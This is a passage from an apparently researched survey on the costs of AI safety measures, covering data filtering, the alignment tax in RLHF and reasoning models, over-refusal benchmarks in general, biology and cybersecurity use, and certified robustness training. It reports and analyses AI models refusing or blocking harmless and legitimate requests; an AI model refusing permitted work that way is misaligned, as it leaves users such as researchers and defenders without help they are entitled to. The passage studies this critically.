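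Shilov and colleagues did test adjacent subjects. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. For comparison, a weak filter deleted only biology articles, and a strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strength setting here is the number of deleted topics, not a classifier threshold. They converted each final loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute ordinary training would have needed to reach the same loss:

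| Method | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Penalty on general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to adjacent subjects, though it did worse on general knowledge. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is harder, because SGTM removed more biology but did much more damage to adjacent subjects. A 95% penalty leaves the model with the biology it could have learned from a twentieth of the compute, and a 99% penalty leaves it with what it could have learned from a hundredth. SGTM's extra removal also added little resistance to fine-tuning, since relearning biology took 92 million tokens after SGTM and 85 million after weak filtering.

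Shilov and colleagues say that SGTM improves the trade-off. Each of their curves follows one training run through successive checkpoints, and at any given loss on adjacent subjects, SGTM had the higher loss on biology. But this compares the finished SGTM model with a partly trained version of the weakly filtered model, which later becomes considerably better at adjacent subjects. Plotting the trade-off across strength settings would require varying how much of the network SGTM reserves or how much text it labels. They did try two gentler versions that let hazardous text change some of the other weights. These preserved more harmless ability, but their trade-off curves were worse than those of both filters. SGTM may well improve the trade-off for a developer who needs very thorough removal, but there is no evidence yet that it beats a weak filter for one who can accept only a small loss of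 ability in adjacent subjects.

A single SGTM run can also produce two models, one with the reserved weights for approved users and one without them for everyone else. But even before deleting the reserved weights, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so approved users would get a model that is weak in biology unless the developer relaxed the masking.

### Does filtering cost nothing?

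The claim that filtering does not reduce benign ability is well supported for abilities far from the filtered subject. The evidence in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the 53 other MMLU subjects and three tests of common sense and reading, which are PIQA (choosing a sensible way to do a household task), HellaSwag (picking the likely next event in an everyday scene) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). None of these three tests needs much biology, so losing biology knowledge would barely affect their scores.

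The design of the experiments also helps general scores. Chen and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others from a larger pool. *Deep Ignorance* repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models reached the same number of tokens. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps. In each case, training on other subjects replaced training on the filtered text. That explains why both Wikipedia filters have negative penalties on general knowledge.

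An average can therefore rise while adjacent subjects get much worse. Wikipedia's classifier uses 64 topics. Suppose that the three adjacent topics each have a penalty of 67%, as under the strict filter, and that the 60 others apart from biology each have one of −15%. The mean is

(3 × 67 − 60 × 15) / 63 = −11%

By this measure, a filter that removed two thirds of the effective training in medicine and chemistry would appear to have improved the model.

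The weak filter's 7% penalty is the clearest evidence that filtering also reduces benign ability. The filter deleted no articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet the model became worse at those subjects. The model evidently learned things from biology articles that help with neighbouring subjects, so even a classifier with perfect precision would do some damage. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to do more damage, because it would also remove the biology in articles filed under other topics.

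It is unclear how large these losses would be in a frontier model. The experiments that found them used models with 254 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment did not test a range of filtering thresholds. Larger models learn more from each example, so they could recover adjacent knowledge from the text that remains. They could also learn hazardous material from the few documents that a filter misses, and a developer who responded with a stricter threshold would lose more harmless text.

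## Safety training and the loss of reasoning ability

After pretraining, developers usually train chat models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers first called such losses an alignment tax, a broader term than safety tax.

### The alignment tax in early assistants

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a very mild intervention reduced models' ability. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On LAMBADA, it caused a small loss at every model size, though the formatting of the questions had a much larger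 effect. They warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce ability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a more intensive intervention. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then trained a reward model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, they used an algorithm called PPO to maximise

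average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x))] + γ × average of log π_new(t)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. π_new(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_start(y|x) is the probability under the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's. If the new model is twice as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is β × 0.69. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text t. β sets the strength of the penalty and γ sets the strength of the last term. Raising either should make the intervention gentler.

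Ouyang and colleagues report these results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning on answers | After PPO, γ = 0 | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, reading (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
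| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's wording matches reference answers and translations. Mixing in pretraining text reversed all of the loss on two tests and most of it on the other two.

Ouyang and colleagues then varied each setting on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Raising γ to 20 or more restored the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP with only a small drop in reward, and a value of 27.8 worked well at every model size. They also set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its default, but the scores never fully recovered and the reward fell significantly. In these runs they used the original GPT-3 as the reference model, so the failure was not due to a reference that had already lost ability.

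The likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on the kinds of prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does little to stop the model from changing on other text. The pretraining text covers many more subjects, so it works as a broad retain set.

However, the pretraining text also reduced one benefit of the training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, PPO alone raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 31.2% to 54.6%. Adding pretraining text erased the gain, leaving the share at 29.7%. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 71.2% with pretraining text and 75.5% without. Contractors' preferences changed little in either case, so a trade-off curve based on their ratings would not have shown the loss.

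InstructGPT is also weak evidence about safety training in particular, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. The finished models still followed most harmful instructions.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, traced a curve without training a new model for each point. If θ₀ is the model's weights before reinforcement learning and θ the weights after it, they used

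θ_average = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

The interpolated model is the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. Values in between give a series of models that need testing but no further training. All of these models lie on the straight line between the old and new ones, so the curve may not include better trade-offs that different training would reach.

The experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As training went on, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension got worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights.

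Averaging also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. This may not conflict with the InstructGPT result, because the replayed text in this comparison was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, and Ouyang and colleagues compared their mix with a KL penalty, not with averaging. Averaging also takes much less compute, since mixing in pretraining text doubled InstructGPT's training time.

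Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the first third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They therefore developed a version with a separate α for each third, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the mean α fixed. They recommend a mean of 0.2, which by their formula moves the weights a fifth of the way to the new model. On Zephyr-7B, the chat model that Li and colleagues used to test RMU, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. Unless these small differences are noise, the original Zephyr was slightly inside the Pareto front on these measures. Lin and colleagues say their method does not fully eliminate the tax.

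### The safety tax on reasoning models

Large reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied a simplified version of how developers make them. The first stage trains an ordinary chat model to reason, and the second trains the resulting model to refuse harmful requests. For the first stage, they used three existing models, s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a DeepSeek model, all with 32 billion parameters and all built on the same Qwen model. For the second, they made five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets:

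- DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed train of thought and a refusal.
- SafeChain has long chains of thought that work through the request before giving a safe answer.

They measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (varied mathematics problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew an answer which a moderation model judged harmful. These are the results for s1.1-32B:

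| Stage | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset almost eliminated these answers, but left the model worse at all three tests than before reasoning training. The SafeChain dataset preserved more reasoning ability, lowering the average by 7.1 points, but it only roughly halved the harmful score.

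The loss under DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise, but the loss under SafeChain is less certain. SafeChain's falls on AIME24 and GPQA amount to 3 of 30 questions and 14 of 198. If the results are independent, the 7.1-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is compatible with no loss. The fall on MATH500, taken by itself, is just large enough to be significant. SafeChain's developers had reported that training on it could improve some reasoning scores, and these results don't rule that out for other models.

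The other two models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain had less consistent effects. The DeepSeek model lost one point, but its harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer, with its harmful score rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Why short refusals do more damage

DirectRefusal repeats the same short train of thought a thousand times. A model can fit this data by learning to stop thinking early on every question, but hard mathematics needs long chains of thought. SafeChain trains the model on long reasoning, so it interferes less with the model's habit of reasoning at length. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training on text resembling a model's own output may change the model less. SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek reasoning model, which would explain why the DeepSeek model lost so little reasoning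 ability.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated the second explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family. They trained it on increasing numbers of DirectRefusal examples, from 100 to 600. Its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and its answers to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that gets worse at mathematics for any reason will also write different answers.

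Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why the wording of the mathematics answers changed so much. If the phrases do appear in those answers, some of the failures at mathematics are refusals. Counting refusals on MATH500 would separate them from reasoning errors.

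Most of the damage to reasoning also seems to have come with very little gain in safety. With only ten DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 89.3% of harmful requests on average across three tests, compared with 38.3% before training and 99.5% after 1,000 examples. The number of examples therefore sets the strength of the training, with steeply diminishing gains in safety, and the usual 1,000 is near the strong end. But ten examples were enough to cause severe over-refusal. The share of harmless requests that the model answered on one test fell from 100% to 51.8%, about as low as after 1,000 examples.

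### A formal definition of the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. The tax is the drop in J from θ₀ to θ, or zero if the score rises. For s1.1-32B, the tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain.

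The measured loss depends on which model is used as the baseline, θ₀. On DROP, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model fine-tuned on contractors' answers scored 15.8, and InstructGPT scored 15.2. InstructGPT's loss is therefore 12.3 points relative to GPT-3 but only 0.6 relative to the fine-tuned model, because nearly all of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning began.

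Because the formula counts gains as zero, noisy tests make the tax look larger. If safety training changed nothing and the measured difference had a standard error of 4.5 points, the average measured tax would still be 1.8 points. Combining tests can make the tax look smaller, because a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Reporting the signed change on each test is safer.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

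SAVeR² trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, it computes one gradient for the safety loss, g_s, and one for the reasoning loss, g_r. Training moves the weights against both gradients. If their inner product is negative, the safety part of the step makes reasoning worse, so the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

This removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1), the inner product is −0.5 and the corrected gradient is (0, 1). Sun and colleagues prove that the correction eliminates the tax to first order, meaning for very small steps. Real steps leave a remainder, which their theorem bounds. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of reasoning used to compute g_r, here mostly mathematics, code and general questions.

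They tested three DeepSeek reasoning models on two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU:

| Model size | General average before (%) | After (%) | Largest fall on one test (points) | Safety average before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 2.0 (MATH500) | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 6.0 (LiveCodeBench) | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 3.1 (MMLU) | 65.8 | 94.3 |

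On these averages, the tax is zero for two models and 0.7 points for the third. The published percentages imply that LiveCodeBench had 166 problems, so the 6-point fall amounts to ten problems and could be due to chance. The fall on MMLU is less likely to be due to chance if the team used the full test. The team also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

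These results support the claim that a model can become much safer with little loss in average reasoning. They don't show that safety training left reasoning intact, because the models were also trained on mathematics and code. A model could gain three points from that training, lose three to safety training and show no net change. A fairer baseline would be the same model after the reasoning training alone, which Sun and colleagues use in their analysis of single steps.

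The contribution of the gradient correction is also unclear. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH500 and solved two fewer coding problems, but both differences are within the noise.

### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues changed the training data but kept the algorithm the same. They asked the target model to restate the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. When an attempt failed, for example because the reasoning never ended, they kept the original text. They then trained the model on the resulting data.

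| Model and safety data | Reasoning before (%) | After original data (%) | After rewritten data (%) | Share of the loss avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61 |

Rewriting the data clearly reduced the loss of reasoning ability, but a loss of 8 to 16 points remained. It also slightly lowered safety with DirectRefusal. The smaller model's average safety score fell from 99.5% with the original data to 96.3% with the rewritten data, and the larger model's fell from 97.0% to 93.9%.

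Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which both use a fixed reasoning template. It helped much less with STAR-1, where the reasoning is more varied. This suggests that breaking up a repeated template matters at least as much as matching the model's own style. Xie and colleagues also held the number of examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. But their earlier run with 600 original examples had scored only 16.4%, so the choice of examples or the randomness of training can apparently shift the result by more than ten points.

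Xie and colleagues seemed to avoid any loss of reasoning ability when they used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, compared with 57.8% on reasoning before safety training. The matching run with the original DirectRefusal data is suspicious, because five of its scores, including all three safety scores, are identical to those of the model before safety training. Either that training had almost no effect or the table contains an error. The result with rewritten data is promising enough to be worth replicating, preferably with larger models.

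### A tax in another form

The evidence so far suggests that these methods remove part of the reasoning tax and replace part of it with wrongful refusals of harmless requests. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests. After SAVeR² training that left out harmless prompts that look harmful, it refused 47.7%. Including such prompts reduced the figure to 22.3% but also lowered safety from 99.0% to 96.1%.

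The safety scores of the version that refused 47.7% match those in the paper's main results, so the nearly unchanged reasoning scores probably belong to the same version. A user who only asks for help with algebra would hardly notice any loss, but someone with innocent questions about poisons or weapons might find this version much less useful than the original model.

Mathematics, coding and general reasoning are all distant from the restricted subjects, but safety training can still greatly reduce scores on them. DirectRefusal, for example, cut s1.1-7B's MATH500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%. By contrast, nearly all the damage RMU did to Zephyr was in subjects adjacent to the restricted ones, and none of the reasoning averages could detect a loss of that kind. GPQA does include biology and chemistry, but these studies combine its subjects into one score, and a separate biology score would use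 only some of its 198 questions.

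## Refusing harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal differs from a loss of knowledge or reasoning because the model can still do the task but refuses to. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model completed only 2.0% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, even without its usual filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to refuse less and handle specialised security tasks, completed 95.0%. Yet Sol did better than the Cyber version in the standard setting of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, so its low completion rate came mainly from refusals rather than a lack of skill. Many of the requests would also help an attacker, so the refusals weren't necessarily mistakes.

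Multiple-choice tests scored like Zephyr's can't detect such refusals. Because the model still has the knowledge, a developer can reduce over-refusal without reteaching it anything, but the remaining knowledge also makes refusal a weaker safeguard. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites an argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the hazardous ability intact.

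### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others concern violence in video games, the definition of a crime or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, made by changing a few words in the harmless ones, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". These are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone.

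Three of the researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong, so the test measures whether a model is willing to answer, not how good its answer is. In a partial refusal, the model both refuses and answers. For instance, Llama 2 declined to help with "killing time" at an airport, then suggested ways to pass the time.

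| Model | Harmless questions fully refused (%) | Partially refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Llama 2's developers dropped the model's system prompt after criticism, including in an early draft of the XSTest paper. Without a system prompt, Mistral 7B rarely refused harmless questions but answered even the most harmful ones. GPT-4 had the best balance. It refused all but one of the harmful questions, but it also fully refused 52% of the harmless questions about fictional characters' private details.

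XSTest soon became too easy, and Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that look harmful and produced 80,000 of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that were likely to trigger a refusal. The team kept the rewritten prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe, along with any rejected prompt to which a model without safety training gave a harmless answer.

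To grade answers to the full set, Cui and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases. They used GPT-4 to grade a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. Refusal rates on the hard set varied enormously, and newer models usually refused less:

| Earlier model | Hard set refused (%) | Later model | Hard set refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8 |
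| GPT-3.5-turbo (first version tested) | 57.4 | GPT-4o | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.0 | Llama-3.1-70B | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0 |

The hard set exaggerates these rates because Cui and colleagues built it from prompts that several leading models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 probably came out too late to influence the selection, which would make them look better than older models.

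Some of the "harmless" prompts may also be harmful. Compared with expert labels, the vote passed 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, the share afterwards would be

(0.10 × 0.16) / (0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.96) = 1.8%

Cui and colleagues say that the true starting share was below 10%. But 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, which is more than the entire hard set, and selecting the prompts that models refuse tends to pick out the harmful ones. Some of the refusals in the table could therefore be correct.

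### A correlation across models

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. A value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. They conclude that most models gain safety in exchange for more over-refusal.

The 32 models differ in size, training data and developer as well as in how strongly their developers trained them to refuse, so this correlation doesn't show the trade-off for any one model. Because it compares only ranks, it also can't be used to estimate how many more harmless requests a particular model would refuse if its safety training were stronger. Mislabelled prompts would raise the correlation too, since a model that is good at recognising harm would refuse harmful prompts in both sets.

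In another experiment, Cui and colleagues compared four models with and without a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe. With the system prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, but also about 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral-large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. Each extra point of harmful prompts refused therefore came with about 1.6 extra points of harmless prompts refused for GPT-3.5-turbo and half a point for Mistral-large. Each model was tested under only two conditions, but the results show that the trade-off can be much steeper for one model than for another.

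### Biology

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 protein-design requests in 47 groups of three. The requests in a group set the same task but name different target proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version one from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and the dual-use version one from a more tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. They also wrote 15 requests that were explicitly aimed at harm and had no legitimate purpose. In May 2026, they ran every request five times on each of 19 models. These are the results for seven of them:

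| Model | Benign refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | Clearly harmful refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The test had only 47 benign requests, so some of these rates are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The change between the two Claude versions is clearer because both received the same requests. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 usually answered, 21 of them benign, and the reverse never happened. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the stricter behaviour brought no measurable gain in safety on this test. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models came with the same policy reason,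 which suggests a filter with standard messages. The increase may come from the filter around Opus 4.7 rather than the model's training.

To measure how well a model distinguishes the levels of risk, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

Grok 4.20 scores highest on this measure, at 0.79, while Opus's score fell from 0.67 to 0.23 between versions. But many dual-use requests have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't always right. If we replace the dual-use requests with the 15 clearly harmful ones, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. Gemini could therefore be judged dangerously permissive or nearly ideal, depending on which requests a model should refuse.

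*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom work. Another 46 tasks read like ordinary research but hide a hazard in an attached file. The study tested ten models, some with two kinds of agent software, making 16 combinations.

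Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. This is partly by design, because the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the team wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. Wintermute and colleagues also say the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so an ideal agent might refuse some of them. Still, the results are strong evidence that these safeguards respond more to vocabulary than to the biology.

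The two refusal rates correlated at 0.91 across the 16 combinations, but as with OR-Bench, this is not a trade-off curve for any one system.

Most of the refusals came from providers' filters, which blocked requests before the models could examine the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A provider could relax such a filter for verified biologists without retraining the model. Letting models inspect the data might also help, but the evidence is still weak. When the team asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether tasks were safe, the share of concealed hazards they refused rose from 13% to between 14.5% and 19.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

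### Cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra

In cybersecurity, defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software, but zero for requests to read system logs. The three models date from 2024, so current rates could be quite different.

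Requests in which students said they had permission drew more refusals (21.8%) than other requests (11.6%). Those students may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission and tried again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. However, they appear to have rewritten only the refused requests, in which case the rate could not have risen, and some of the drop may be chance. A model can still reasonably give little weight to a claim of permission, because an attacker can make the same claim.

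OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and limited its dangerous cybersecurity abilities for everyone except selected users. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classes Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

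According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra can review code for security problems and fix them, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Defenders use them to decide what to repair first and to check that a repair works. OpenAI planned to give advanced access first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

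Many of these refusals are intentional, unlike a refusal to say where to buy a can of coke. A proof-of-concept exploit helps an attacker as much as a defender, and the request often doesn't reveal who is asking. Verifying users gives the provider information that refusal training can't extract from the prompt, so verification can improve the trade-off itself. Defenders without approval will still have legitimate requests refused. Even approved defenders may need a differently trained model, because Daybreak Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

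OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is better at helping with legitimate ones. This doesn't contradict the warning about friction, because OpenAI ran these tests without the public version's filters and monitors, and the harmless requests covered sensitive topics in general, not specifically the work of security professionals.

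### Base rates

Most of these benchmarks deliberately use prompts that are likely to trigger refusals, so their results don't estimate how often ordinary users get one. Even a very low rate of false refusals can greatly outnumber the correct ones, however, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones:

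| Type of request | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,094 refusals, 95 (0.9%) are correct. Refusing all 100 harmful requests would raise this share only to 1.0%. For half of the refusals to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The model's Youden's J would be 0.94, because J is the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests and doesn't depend on how many requests of each kind there are.

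It doesn't follow that the model should refuse less. If each correct refusal prevents harm H on average and each false one costs C, the refusals are worthwhile when

95 × H > 9,999 × C

or when H is more than about 105 times C. That could easily be true of help with a biological weapon, and false of help with a minor prank. H also has to be the harm that the refusal actually prevents, which is small if the person can get the same answer from another model.

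False refusals matter more when an agent carries out a long task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of a refusal that ended the task, the agent would fail about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice, refusals concentrate on certain subjects, so most tasks would fail less often and a few much more often.

The same unevenness affects individual users. A false refusal rate of 1% could mean that 2% of harmless requests resemble harmful ones and the model refuses half of those. Most people would then almost never see a refusal, while a virologist whose questions all fall within that 2% would have half of them refused.

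## Adaptive certified training and the ART-score

Refusal rates and robust accuracy come from tests, so a new attack or a cleverer prompt can always show that a model is less robust than it seemed. Certified training, by contrast, produces image classifiers for which one can often prove that no alteration within a limit ε changes the network's correct prediction. This training greatly reduces standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network scored 91.84% with ordinary training and only 48.94% with FastIBP, a common form of certified training. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) introduces ACERT, a method that recovers some of this accuracy, and proposes the ART-score as a single measure of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

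### Interval bound propagation

To certify an image, one has to show that the correct class gets the highest score under every permitted alteration. For a large network, an exact answer can take impractically long to compute. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast approximation. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and calculates each layer's intervals from those of the layer before:

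new centre = W × old centre + b

new half-width = |W| × old half-width

W holds the layer's weights, |W| the same weights with any minus signs removed, and b the constants the layer adds. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

Take an invented network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons that give the scores of two classes:

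correct class = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 0.9

wrong class = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 0.1

If x₁ and x₂ can each change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The correct class then scores at least 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the wrong class at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The correct class stays ahead, so IBP certifies the input at ε = 0.1. The next table repeats the calculation for larger changes and adds the correct class's smallest actual lead under any allowed change.

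| ε | Lowest correct score | Highest wrong score | Lead according to IBP | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

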